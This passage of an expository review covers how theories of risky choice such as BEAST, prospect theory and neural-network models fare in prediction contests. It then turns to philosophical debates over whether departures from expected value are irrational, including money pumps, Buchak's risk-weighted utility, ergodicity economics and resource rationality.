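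Racetrack odds also reflect the total money bet on each horse, so a minority who love long shots could produce some of the bias while everyone else comes close to maximising expected value. In 1988, Kelly Busche and Christopher Hall found no such bias in Hong Kong, where far more money was bet on each race than at American tracks.

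## Which theories predict choices best?

A single choice problem can discredit a theory or make it look better than it is, and researchers who design the problems usually have a theory in mind. Prediction contests reduce researchers' freedom to pick problems that suit their views, because the organisers draw many problems at random from a wide range. The organisers publish some of the results so that researchers can build models, then score the models on problems the modellers haven't seen.

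### How a contest scores a theory

A theory with more adjustable parts can fit known choices more closely, but some of what it fits is chance. The extra parts improve predictions on new problems only if they capture something that people do regularly.

Researchers usually score theories by mean squared error. If 70% of people take a gamble and a model predicts 60%, the squared error is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. A theory that doesn't allow for random error must predict 0% or 100%, so even if it correctly predicts the majority's choice here, its squared error is 0.09. Some researchers instead count how often a model predicts the majority's choice, which treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one.

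A model with a low error may not describe how people think, since prospect theory can also fit the choices of computer programs that follow simple rules. Contests therefore test only whether people choose as if they followed a theory, and can rule out an account of the mental steps only if it predicts the wrong choices.

### How BEAST works

The most successful theory in these contests is BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, which the psychologist Ido Erev and four colleagues published in 2017. In BEAST, a person chooses option B over option A if

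One model predicts that a person will choose option B over option A when the difference in their expected values (B minus A), plus the difference in their average imagined payoffs (B minus A), plus a random error, is greater than zero.

The first part is ordinary expected value. For the second, the person imagines between one and three outcomes of each option, using one of four "sampling tools" each time:

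- The unbiased tool draws payoffs at their stated probabilities.
- The uniform tool treats all of an option's payoffs as equally likely.
- The pessimistic tool takes each option's worst payoff. It works like the uniform tool if no gain is possible or the worst payoffs are too similar.
- The sign tool draws payoffs like the unbiased tool, but treats all gains as equally large and all losses as equally large.

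The person imagines having the same luck with both options, so whenever they imagine winning with a 20% chance, they also imagine winning with a 25% chance.

With its prizes cut, the common-ratio problem offers a choice between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4. The table shows how much better or worse the gamble is than the sure amount under each tool.

| Tool | Imagined difference | Average |
|---|---|---|
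| Unbiased | +$1 (80%) or −$3 (20%) | +$0.20 |
| Uniform | +$1 (50%) or −$3 (50%) | −$1.00 |
| Pessimistic | −$3 | −$3.00 |
| Sign | 0 (80%) or −$4 (20%) | −$0.80 |

If the person uses the unbiased tool half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the imagined difference averages −$0.70. Adding the $0.20 difference in expected value gives −$0.50, so the person leans towards the sure $3. Without the random error, someone who imagines one outcome takes the gamble 62% of the time. This falls to 38% with two outcomes and 23% with three, because one imagined failure outweighs two imagined wins.

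When the chances fall to 25% for the $3 and 20% for the $4, both options can pay nothing. The pessimistic tool then works like the uniform one, which gives each prize an even chance. The total becomes about +$0.21, and the person leans towards the $4. BEAST thus produces the common-ratio effect without a curved value function or a weighting function. The random error moves the predicted choice rates in both problems towards 50%.

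In the BEAST model, people who see the results of their choices use the three biased tools less and less, and the unbiased tool draws on the results they have seen. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) describe the two main influences in BEAST as expected value and the probability of regretting the choice. A small sample usually favours the option that gives the better result most often, and people tend to move towards that option when they get feedback.

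Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, give BEAST a bolder interpretation, in which people behave as if they doubted the stated odds and used the description only as a reminder of similar situations in their past. The formula doesn't require this interpretation, because someone who believed every stated probability but thought of only two or three outcomes would make the same choices before getting any feedback.

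### The contests of 2015 and 2018

The 2015 contest used 150 problems, which 446 people answered in laboratories at the Technion and the Hebrew University. Some problems tested for the effects that prospect theory was designed to explain, and others involved gambles with unknown odds. Each person faced the same choice 25 times, with no feedback on the first five tries. After each later try, they saw what both options had paid. According to Erev and colleagues, some entrants started from prospect theory's assumptions and refined its predictions with machine learning, but all the best models used BEAST's assumptions.

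The second contest, in 2018, added 120 problems and reserved 60 of them for the test. Across the two contests, 926 people made 694,500 decisions. Forty-six teams registered, and the organisers received 20 models by the deadline. The figures below come from the 2019 version of the organisers' report.

The winner, later named BEAST-GB, combines BEAST with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees use a description of the problem, 13 measures that reflect psychological ideas in BEAST, and BEAST's own prediction. Plonsky and colleagues measured accuracy by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored 23.7, and the runner-up, a version of BEAST with no machine learning, scored 22.7. The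 only entry that used no behavioural theory finished 16th with 15.2.

These results show that psychological theory helps when data are limited, but they don't establish that the winner was the best entry, since fourteen others did not do significantly worse. The organisers had published BEAST's code beforehand as a benchmark, so all seven teams that combined theory with machine learning had a reason to use it. Prospect theory was also not designed to cover choices made after feedback, which were four fifths of the choices in each problem.

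The organisers therefore compared theories on choices with stated odds and no feedback. They scored each theory on 48 new problems, first alone and then as an input to a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Theory | Error by itself | Error as an input to a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| Prospect theory with random error | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
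| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 0.0311 |
| Prospect theory without random error | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 |

The first column penalises the last two theories heavily because they predict that everyone will make the same choice. In the second column, the forest can learn how often people depart from the prediction. The priority heuristic then does much better but is still last, and prospect theory's error is still about twice BEAST's.

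The ranking may depend on whether researchers try to predict individuals' choices or the share of a group that picks each option. In a separate comparison of 58 published models on individuals' choices, a version of prospect theory came first, both for gambles with only gains and for those that mixed gains and losses.

### Letting networks find the best version of each theory

A theory can also lose a contest because its supporters chose the wrong formula. Prospect theory might have done better with a different value curve, but testing every possible curve takes far more data than the contests produced. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), David Bourgin and colleagues identified the shortage of data as the main obstacle to using machine learning on such choices. They proposed training a neural network on an existing theory's predictions before training it on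 real choices. They also introduced choices13k, a dataset of people's online answers to more than 13,000 problems.

In 2021, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 of these problems to search for the best possible version of each theory. For expected utility, they had a neural network learn the utility function u from the data, with no formula specified in advance. The rest of the theory stayed fixed, so the probability of choosing A was

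1 / (1 + e^(−η × (expected utility of A − expected utility of B))),

where η measures how consistently people choose the better option. For prospect theory, a second network learned the weighting function. Other networks had fewer restrictions, and the freest could use all the information about both gambles in any way. Peterson and colleagues tested each network on problems that it had not seen.

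| Network | What it can learn | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | a utility for each payoff | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | a utility for each payoff and a weight for each probability | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | when to use each of two utility functions and two weighting functions | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted | any pattern that involves both gambles | 84.8% |

The article's main text doesn't report a score for plain expected value. Expected value is expected utility with a straight-line u, so it should do no better than the first row unless the learned curve fits noise in the data.

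Learning the best probability weights improved the score by only nine problems in a thousand. Letting the network value each gamble in any way at all reduced squared error more, and letting the value of one gamble depend on the other reduced it most. This last result is evidence against both expected utility and prospect theory, which value each gamble independently of the alternative. None of 21 other well-known theories did better than prospect theory on these data. BEAST did best when the networks had little training data, but the unrestricted network overtook it as the data grew.

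The best weighting function also overweighted small probabilities much less than usual. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems, since classic experiments concentrate on problems that show the effect. Feedback may be another reason, because people who learn from results tend to give rare outcomes less weight. Only 1,039 problems in choices13k have neither feedback nor unknown odds, so most of the 9,831 must have had at least one.

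### Choosing between theories

The unrestricted network predicts well but is hard to interpret. Peterson and colleagues added restrictions back one at a time and found that the network mostly multiplied payoffs by probabilities and added up the results, as the classic theories do. Unlike in those theories, the value of a payoff depended on the other payoffs on offer.

They built the mixture of theories to capture this in a simpler form. It has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is loss averse. It also has two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities as they are and one that overweights small ones. Two small networks look at both gambles and decide how to blend each pair. Suppose that the second weighting function turns a 10% chance into 20%. If the network gives that function 30% of the influence, the 10% chance counts as

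0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%.

In another problem the same chance might count as 10% or 19%. The blend of utility functions depends mainly on the highest and lowest payoffs and how widely the payoffs vary. The blend of weighting functions depends mainly on the lowest payoff and the number of losses. If one gamble dominates the other, the model uses neither blend and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble.

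The mixture predicted as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data. After Peterson and colleagues adjusted it to individual participants, it also predicted their choices slightly better than the best standard formula for prospect theory, with an error of 0.058 against 0.063. The model suggests that loss aversion and probability weighting are responses to certain kinds of problem rather than fixed traits. But it doesn't explain why people respond as they do, and its fixed share of dominated choices may reflect who took part more than how people weigh risks.

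### Extra noise in the online data

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network trained on one dataset could predict choices in another. If choices13k represents human choice in general, a network trained on it should also do well on the smaller laboratory datasets. The table shows the errors on problems not used in training.

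| Network | 2015 contest | 2018 contest | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 2015 contest | 0.0053 | 0.0064 | 0.0277 |
| Trained on choices13k | 0.0194 | 0.0238 | 0.0130 |
| Trained on the 2015 contest, with added noise | 0.0143 | 0.0148 | 0.0153 |

Each network predicted choices much less accurately on datasets other than the one it was trained on. The first two networks disagreed most when one option was clearly better than the other, and in those cases the online choices were closer to 50:50. In nearly all the laboratory problems with a dominated gamble, 84% to 100% of people chose the better option, compared with 62% to 97% online.

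Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were choosing more randomly. They took the laboratory network's predictions and assumed that some participants guessed, while the rest chose like the laboratory participants but less consistently. The best fit had 27.6% of participants guessing. For the others, it multiplied the log odds of each predicted choice by 0.62. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose an option, this brings the share down to 86% among those who don't guess, and including the guessers gives

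0.276 × 50% + 0.724 × 86% ≈ 76%.

These two numbers removed most of the difference in the last column. This doesn't prove that a quarter of the participants guessed, because this kind of model can't separate guessing from other habits that push choices towards 50:50. But a network trained on choices13k learns those habits along with any general features of human choice, and more data from the same source would not solve this problem.

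A model that keeps its accuracy when the setting changes is more useful to a theorist than one that fits a single dataset slightly better. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the published version of the organisers' report, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) found that BEAST-GB predicted choices in two large datasets better than dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. In experimental settings on which it had not been trained, its predictions were also better than those made by carrying over people's observed choices from one setting to another.

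### Models built with language models

Large language models offer a new way to predict choices because they can work from written descriptions. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on part of choices13k and tested it on 104 other problems. GPT-4o predicted 89% of majority choices, the same as BEAST-GB, with a slightly higher squared error (0.0104 against 0.0094). With so few test problems, that difference is weak evidence that BEAST-GB is more accurate.

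They then used 1,000 pairs of gambles described without numbers. For example, a sure payment might be described as a consistent option that can't bring any surprisingly high rewards. About 31 people made each choice. GPT-4o had an error of 0.0121 after training on other choices of this kind, and 0.0110 after training on numerical gambles as well. Predictions based on BEAST's psychological features, which a language model extracted from the descriptions, had an error of 0.0395. Marantz and Plonsky suggest that people may choose differently when options are described in words. The language model may also have extracted the features badly, and theories other than BEAST might still help.

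A language model that predicts well is even harder to interpret than an ordinary neural network. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, instead used a language model to propose short formulas, which a search program then tested and improved. Their 2,640 participants each played a supplier who could offer a promotion to one of two customers. The promotion might raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or customer B's from 5% to 10%. Promoting to A gives 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16 expected purchases, and promoting to B gives 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

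People usually chose the customer whose chance of buying would rise more, which was also the choice with the higher expected value. The formulas that best predicted their choices used these increases and the customer's chance of buying after the promotion, rather than the exact expected payoff. Prospect theory also predicted the choices well when Hong and colleagues applied it to the probabilities of making no sales, one sale or two. But half the participants never saw those probabilities and would have had to work them out, so prospect theory is an implausible description of their thinking even though it predicted their choices well. Showing the other participants the full probabilities changed their choices but did not bring them closer to maximising expected value.

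### How few rules would be enough?

None of the contests directly measures whether people rely on a handful of simple rules. *How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) proposes a way to measure this without fitting any parameters. It starts with eight rules. Three are based on a single payoff of each option, either the worst, the best or the most likely. Three others are based on the most striking contrast between payoffs (salience), the largest gain one might miss (regret), or the largest drop below an option's most likely payoff (disappointment). The last two are to choose the left option and to choose the right option, so every choice agrees with at least one rule.

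A computer then assigns each of a person's choices to one rule that would have produced it, and tries to use as few rules as possible. If s₁ is the share of choices assigned to the first rule, and so on, the score is the highest possible value of

s₁² + s₂² + … + s₈².

Suppose someone makes ten choices, five of them on the left and five on the right. With only the left and right rules, the score is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If salience can account for eight of the choices and the other two are both on the right, the score rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The more meaningful rules therefore contribute an excess of 0.18.

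Seror applied this to 686 people from the 2018 contest data, using only choices made after feedback began. The average score was 0.545, but the left and right rules alone gave 0.517, so the excess was just 0.028. Salience alone accounted for about 40% of this excess. Adding the most likely payoff raised the share to 71%, and adding regret as well raised it to 82%.

Seror tested whether even this small excess was meaningful by comparing people's scores with scores from choices simulated under four theories. Seror fitted expected value, expected utility and prospect theory to each person separately, but kept BEAST's published settings, which are the same for everyone. For each theory, the table shows how many people scored significantly higher than the simulated choices, at the 1% level.

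| Theory, with random error | People whose choices were more rule-like |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 65% |
| Expected utility | 57% |
| Prospect theory | 53% |
| BEAST | 45% |

The apparent failure of all four depends on treating each person's 20 to 28 problems as fixed. When Seror also resampled the problems, the figure for prospect theory fell from 53% to 11%, or from 62% to 23% at the looser 5% standard. In the 2015 contest data the excess was only 0.006. So there is some evidence for a small set of shared rules, but it is weak, at least for these eight. Seror doesn't claim that people actually use the rules that score best.

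### What this means for the rival accounts

Expected value predicts choices better in these contests than its reputation suggests. BEAST includes it unmodified, and the mixture of theories often leaves probabilities unweighted. Across a broad range of problems, people tend to choose the option with the higher average payoff, and the famous violations occur in a small part of that range. However, expected value with random error does not fully account for people's choices, because models that add to it predict new choices better, which they could not do if the remaining errors were purely random.

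The most damaging result for prospect theory is that the value people place on a gamble depends on the alternative. Better utility and probability-weighting curves can't fix this, because the networks were already fitted to find the best ones. Prospect theory's loss aversion and probability weighting remain in the mixture, but only for some problems.

The contests are evidence against the priority heuristic as a general rule, but not against all simple rules. BEAST's pessimistic tool compares worst payoffs, much as the heuristic does in its first step, but it has limited influence because people in the model also consider the average payoff. This gives some support to Gigerenzer's view of a mental toolbox, provided that one of the tools is close to expected value.

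Resource rationality receives the least direct support. BEAST's designers chose its four tools because they reproduced known behaviour, rather than deriving them from the effort that thinking takes, although imagining two or three outcomes looks like a way to save effort. The model can predict well without the assumption that its tools are the best available.

Erev and colleagues suggest adding a contest for explanations. Each entrant would describe a model on one page, and judges would use only that page to work out what the model predicts for new problems. A model would do well if the judges' answers matched both its predictions and people's choices. BEAST-GB, whose trees use 38 inputs, might well lose such a contest to plain BEAST.

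## When is a departure from expected value irrational?

A theory can predict a choice without showing whether it was a good one. Someone who takes a sure $20 over a 90% chance of $25 gives up $2.50 on average, which is a mistake if the standard is expected value. The choice may still maximise expected utility, because that theory allows any utility function. However, Rabin showed that a utility function curved enough to explain such caution implies absurd choices at larger stakes. Calling the choice biased requires a reason to prefer one standard to another.

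### The long run

The oldest defence of maximising expected value is that it makes more money in the long run. If someone plays a gamble many times and the plays are independent, the law of large numbers makes the average payoff very likely to be close to the expected value. Over 10,000 plays of a 90% chance of $25, the average falls between $22.35 and $22.65 about 95% of the time. Taking a sure $20 each time instead would earn roughly $25,000 less in total.

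The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives several reasons why the law of large numbers doesn't settle whether a single choice should maximise expected value. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and the options differ each time. Results may also be linked. For example, a patient who stays ill after one course of antibiotics is more likely to stay ill after the next, because resistant bacteria may have spread. Even over many independent trials, the law makes an average close to the expected value very probable but doesn't guarantee it.

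A defender can reply that all of a person's small gambles form one long series, since the law of large numbers also covers a mixture of different gambles if none is much larger than the rest. This is a good reason to follow expected value when little is at stake, as with the $20 above or the extra premium for a low insurance deductible, but not when deciding whether to insure a house.

The point about probability is harder to answer. The argument assumes that a sensible person goes by what is very likely to happen over many plays and disregards the small chance of a disastrous run. But the argument was meant to establish, among other things, how much weight to give unlikely disasters.

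The psychologist Lola Lopes argued in 1981 that deciding in the short run differs from deciding in the long run, so it can be reasonable to refuse a single favourable bet but accept a hundred of them, as Samuelson's colleague said he would. Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel defended utility theory against this argument in 1983. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, recalls that Lopes wrote a reply that was never published.

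### Money pumps

The best-known modern argument for expected utility tries to show that people who violate the axioms will pay for something they could have had for free, and it doesn't rely on averages. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates it with a professor offered three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers the full post to the associate one and the associate post to the assistant one, because each step up in rank costs only a little pay. But the professor prefers the assistant post to the full one, because it pays much more. A dean who charges $20 for each swap can lead the professor from the full post to the assistant one, then to the associate one and back to the full post, for a total of $60.

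A professor who foresaw all three offers would avoid this by stopping after the first swap. Gustafsson therefore changes the order. The dean first asks for $20 to leave the professor with the full post. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to swap the full post for the associate post, and if the professor refuses that too, for the assistant post. The professor would accept the last offer, so the second choice is between the associate and assistant posts, and the professor would take the associate one. The first choice is therefore between the full post minus $20 and the associate post, and the professor pays the $20 despite foreseeing every offer.

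A similar scheme can take money from someone who shows the common-ratio effect. Suppose a woman prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. She owns a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where she would have an 80% chance of $4,000, so her overall chance of winning is 20%. A trader announces that if she reaches the second stage, he will offer her a sure $3,000 in exchange for the gamble. She knows she would accept, so she now effectively has a 25% chance of $3,000, which she likes less. She pays him, say, $10 not to make the offer, though she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing the offer later.

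This argument supports having consistent preferences, but not maximising expected value. Bernoulli's merchant, who pays 800 rubles to avoid an expected loss of 500, satisfies the axioms and can't be money-pumped. The argument also applies only to people who combine the two stages correctly. When Kahneman and Tversky described a game in stages and asked people to choose before it began, most chose the $3,000. Someone who did so would have no reason to pay the trader.

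Gigerenzer reports that he, Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig found more than 100 studies in which people's preferences violated transitivity, as the professor's do, but no evidence that anyone had become a money pump as a result. Many of these studies were probably not designed to detect such losses. Gustafsson's argument also requires only a possible situation in which the person would be exploited, so the lack of known victims doesn't refute it, but does weaken the case for protecting people from their own inconsistency.

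### Caring about risk itself

The philosopher Lara Buchak denies that every rational person maximises expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, illustrates her objection with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for sure to a coin toss for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other enjoys the second as much as the first but wants to be certain of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory can account for both preferences only with a utility function that flattens after the first cup, which misdescribes the drinker who enjoys both cups equally.

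Buchak adds a third ingredient to utility and probability, a risk function r that measures how much a person cares about benefits that come only in the better cases. For a gamble with two outcomes, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u(worse outcome) + r(p) × [u(better outcome) − u(worse outcome)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p², the coin toss is worth 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 cups to the second coffee drinker, who therefore takes the sure cup. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility.

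The same risk function can produce the usual answers to Allais's problem. Let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. In the first question, the gamble has a 99% chance of paying at least $1 million and a 10% chance of paying $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.990, slightly less than the sure million, which is worth 1. In the second question, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.020, while the 11% chance of $1 million is worth only 0.11² = 0.012.

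Buchak's formula is mathematically close to prospect theory's probability weighting, but she treats the weights as a legitimate attitude instead of a distortion. The formula requires only that r never falls as p rises from 0 to 1, so it also permits prospect theory's weighting curve. With the 1992 weights for gains and a straight utility function, a person would pay $4.66 for a 10% chance of winning $25 and $17.79 for a 90% chance. The same person would pay $7.21 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25 and $20.34 to avoid a 90% chance. These choices show the whole fourfold pattern, and on Buchak's account none of them is a mistake. But the formula has no reference point, so it doesn't justify changing an answer when an experimenter describes a gain as a smaller loss.

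An expected-utility theorist can also accept Allais's answers by counting regret as part of the outcome. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million is then worse than winning nothing after turning down a long shot. But if any difference between situations may count, no set of choices can violate the theory. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, but then someone has to decide which regrets are rational.

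### The main reply to Buchak

The most widely discussed objection to theories like Buchak's concerns plans over time. Someone with a straight utility function and r(p) = p/(2 − p) shows the common-ratio effect, values the 20% chance of $4,000 at about $16 more than the 25% chance of $3,000, and would pay the trader his $10. In a related case from the philosopher Rachael Briggs, a person turns down free information that comes with a bonus, because the information would lead them to make later choices they now dislike.

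In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak offers two responses to this problem. A resolute person decides now to refuse the trader's later offer, sticks to the plan and loses nothing. A person who can't bind their later self has to treat that self's choices as someone else's. On that view, the person could not have kept the ticket for free at any one moment, and paying was the best option available. When two people each do their best and end up with a result neither likes, most theorists don't call either of them irrational.

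Gustafsson rejects both answers. He argues that the person's preferences are at fault because they put the free option out of reach. The resolute answer is the stronger of the two, since people do keep to plans. But it requires a person who reaches the second stage to turn down $3,000 while preferring it to the gamble. Whether that is admirable or foolish depends on whether a choice should take account of how the person got there. A premise of the money-pump argument is that it should not.

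Pettigrew (2020) defends the orthodox theory in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*. One of his arguments, as Buchak describes it, treats the value of an option as an estimate of what it will turn out to be worth. Suppose a person can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A winning bet is worth 100, a losing bet nothing, and not betting 50. Expected utility values all three options at 50, while Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. However the coin lands, the squared errors total 5,000 for expected utility and 6,250 for Buchak's formula. Buchak answers that someone who cares more about bad results has reason to care more about errors in estimating them, and that values are meant to rank options, not to forecast their results. Pettigrew's argument seems to assume what it sets out to prove, because squared error gives equal weight to misjudging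 good and bad results.

Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that the theory applies only when outcomes include everything that matters to the person. On this view, even a guaranteed million dollars is not a certain outcome, because the life that follows is uncertain, so the theory does not easily produce the usual Allais preferences.

### Maximising growth

The physicist Ole Peters proposes a different standard. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he argues that many puzzles in economics disappear once one asks whether a process is ergodic, which roughly means that the average over many people at one time equals the average for one person over a long time. When the two averages differ, Peters thinks people should maximise the growth rate of their own wealth over time.

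Phenomenal World's *Decision Making in a Dynamic World* (2020), a sympathetic account, gives the example of a player who starts with £100 and repeatedly tosses a coin. Heads adds 50% to the player's wealth, and tails removes 40%. After one toss the player has £150 or £60, so the average is £105. After two tosses the possible results are £225, £90 (in two ways) and £36. The average has risen to £110.25, but three players in four have lost money.

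After 100 tosses the average is about £13,150. The median player, with 50 heads and 50 tails, has

£100 × 1.5⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵⁰ ≈ £0.52,

and about 86% of players have less than they started with. A few enormous winners produce the high average. For one person who keeps playing, wealth changes in the long run by a factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 per toss, a loss of about 5%. Expected value recommends the bet and growth maximisation rejects it. If players could risk only part of their wealth each time, the highest growth rate, 0.6% per toss, would come from risking a quarter.

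For bets that multiply wealth, this rule gives the same answers as Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, but Peters derives the logarithm from the way wealth compounds instead of from how people value money. When the stake stays fixed, winnings add up rather than compound, and the bet with the highest expected value gives the highest growth. The rule is nearly risk-neutral for small bets, so anyone with savings who takes the sure $20 over the 90% chance of $25 is still making a mistake.

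Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020, *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*) reject Peters's proposal. A summary from the Tinbergen Institute, one of their institutions, says his work rests entirely on elementary errors (*Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem*, 2020). A social-media post collected by Altmetric, apparently by one of the three, states the objection more usefully. It calls the theory "faithful to only a narrow subset of preferences".

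Someone with £100 who needs £150 tonight to avoid eviction has a good reason to take the coin toss once. Expected utility allows for that, but under growth maximisation everyone with £100 should make the same choice. The rule also excludes any bet with even a slight chance of losing everything, however large the prize, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. And a growth rate is a long-run average, so it is no more informative than expected value for someone who will play only once. The coin game is a strong argument against using expected value for repeated bets with a large share of one's wealth, but it doesn't establish a standard for all choices.

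### When the odds are unknown

All these standards need a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Gigerenzer argues that people rarely have one outside the laboratory. He takes the term "small world" from Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility to personal probabilities. In a small world, the person knows every possible future state and consequence. Savage thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory where unforeseen things can happen, or to problems too hard to compute. A traveller who wants the shortest round trip through 61 towns, for example, has more routes to compare than there are atoms in the universe.

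Gigerenzer says that in large worlds a simple rule can do better than a complicated calculation because it is less affected by chance features of past data. His group and economists at the Bank of England found that simple rules beat complex models for setting banks' capital requirements when data were scarce and extreme losses were common. They then devised short decision trees for predicting bank failures.

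This is a good reason not to judge a business decision by its expected utility. It is a much weaker excuse for the answers to Allais's questions, which are small worlds, like the lotteries and roulette that Gigerenzer himself gives as examples of known risk. People may bring habits from large worlds into the laboratory, as Erev and colleagues suggest when they interpret BEAST as reflecting doubt about the stated odds. That would explain the choices, but it would not make them right for the problems as stated.

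Gigerenzer's quarrel with Kahneman and Tversky was mainly about judgements of probability. In their most famous problem, people read a description of a woman, Linda, that suggests she is a feminist and not a bank teller. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer objected that many statisticians don't assign probabilities to single events, so nobody should impose such probabilities on others as a norm. He also pointed out that the error largely disappears when people estimate how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

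In their 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky called Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism" and argued that people's judgements of frequency also show large, systematic biases. According to Gigerenzer, they answered the complaint that their heuristics were too vague by saying it would be unwise to insist on models of the mental steps as the main way to make progress. Their argument about norms was stronger than his, since a statistician's refusal to assign a probability to a statement about Linda doesn't justify someone else giving two probabilities that contradict each other. But Gigerenzer was more convincing about vagueness, because a heuristic without stated steps can explain almost any error after the fact.

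### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments can't show human reasoning to be irrational. In his view, norms of reasoning come only from ordinary people's intuitions about particular cases. Theorists systematise these intuitions, much as linguists derive a grammar from what native speakers find acceptable. Cohen concluded that human competence can't conflict with the norms, because the norms describe it. Wrong answers in experiments must therefore come from slips, misleading questions, lack of mathematical training, or an experimenter who has applied the wrong norm.

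The argument is hard to apply when intuitions conflict, as they do about independence. Savage himself gave the usual answers to Allais's problem, then changed one after setting out the prizes as numbered tickets. Paul Slovic and Tversky reported in 1974 that many people continued to violate independence after reading a clear argument for it. In 2022, however, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found that many people wanted their choices to satisfy such axioms, and revised choices that didn't. Cohen's method doesn't settle whether to revise the general principle or the particular choice, and people seem to disagree about which to revise.

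The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West answered Cohen and similar critics in 2000 by studying who makes the errors. They found that people who made errors on one task tended to make them on others, which would not happen if errors were random slips. People with higher cognitive ability also gave the textbook answer more often on many tasks, and there would be no particular reason to expect this if experimenters were using the wrong norm. On a few tasks this link was missing or reversed, and Stanovich and West considered the textbook answer more doubtful in those cases.

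This is evidence against treating all errors as slips, but weaker evidence about which norms are correct. Able people may have learned the textbook rule at school or guessed what the psychologist wanted, and they can share the same mistake. For gambles, the test supports consistency as a norm more than it supports expected value. The meta-analysis of 30 studies linked ability to fewer errors but not to less risk aversion, and most of the Harvard students with perfect maths scores did not consistently choose by expected value.

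### Does resource rationality excuse everything?

Under resource rationality, a less strict standard, a departure is reasonable if it comes from the best strategy after accounting for the time and effort of thinking. This doesn't settle the disputes above, because applying the standard still requires expected utility, or some rival, to score the results. Critics also worry that it is too forgiving, since a researcher who can choose how heavily to count time and effort, and which prior beliefs and goals to attribute to the person, can make anything look optimal.

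Any strategy, however foolish, can be made the best one by assuming that it takes no effort and that every other strategy takes effort worth more than the largest possible reward. Less extreme assumptions can do the same for the choice of a sure $20 over a 90% chance of $25. Working out the expected value may take more than $2.50 worth of effort. The person may expect experimenters to exaggerate and believe that the chance is really 75%, which makes the gamble worth $18.75. Or the person's goal may be to go home with something. The single choice fits all three explanations equally well.

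Even the measure of success varies between models. Bhui and colleagues list three common ones, which are conveying as much information as possible, minimising squared error, and maximising reward. Suppose that a person can sort payoffs only into "small" and "large", and that 90% of payoffs are spread evenly between $0 and $10 and the rest between $10 and $100. A dividing line at $5.56 conveys the most information, because half the payoffs fall on each side. A line at about $37 minimises squared error. Someone using the first line can't tell $6 from $60, and someone using the second can't tell $10 from $30, yet each line is optimal by its own measure. According to Bhui and colleagues, decision by sampling, which approximates the information measure, has described choices for real money better than models that maximise accuracy or reward. If so, the model that best describes people is not the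 one in which they earn the most, and calling the behaviour it describes rational needs a further argument.

In commentaries on Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complained that the resource-rational approach doesn't limit what may count as a constraint, so models of different abilities often use constraints with nothing in common. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford pointed out that resource-rational models are more varied than the article suggested. Dobromir Rahnev objected that the article sometimes moved from proposing a method for building models to claiming that people really are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths replied that they were proposing a method, which extends rational modelling to mental processes and to how people could improve them.

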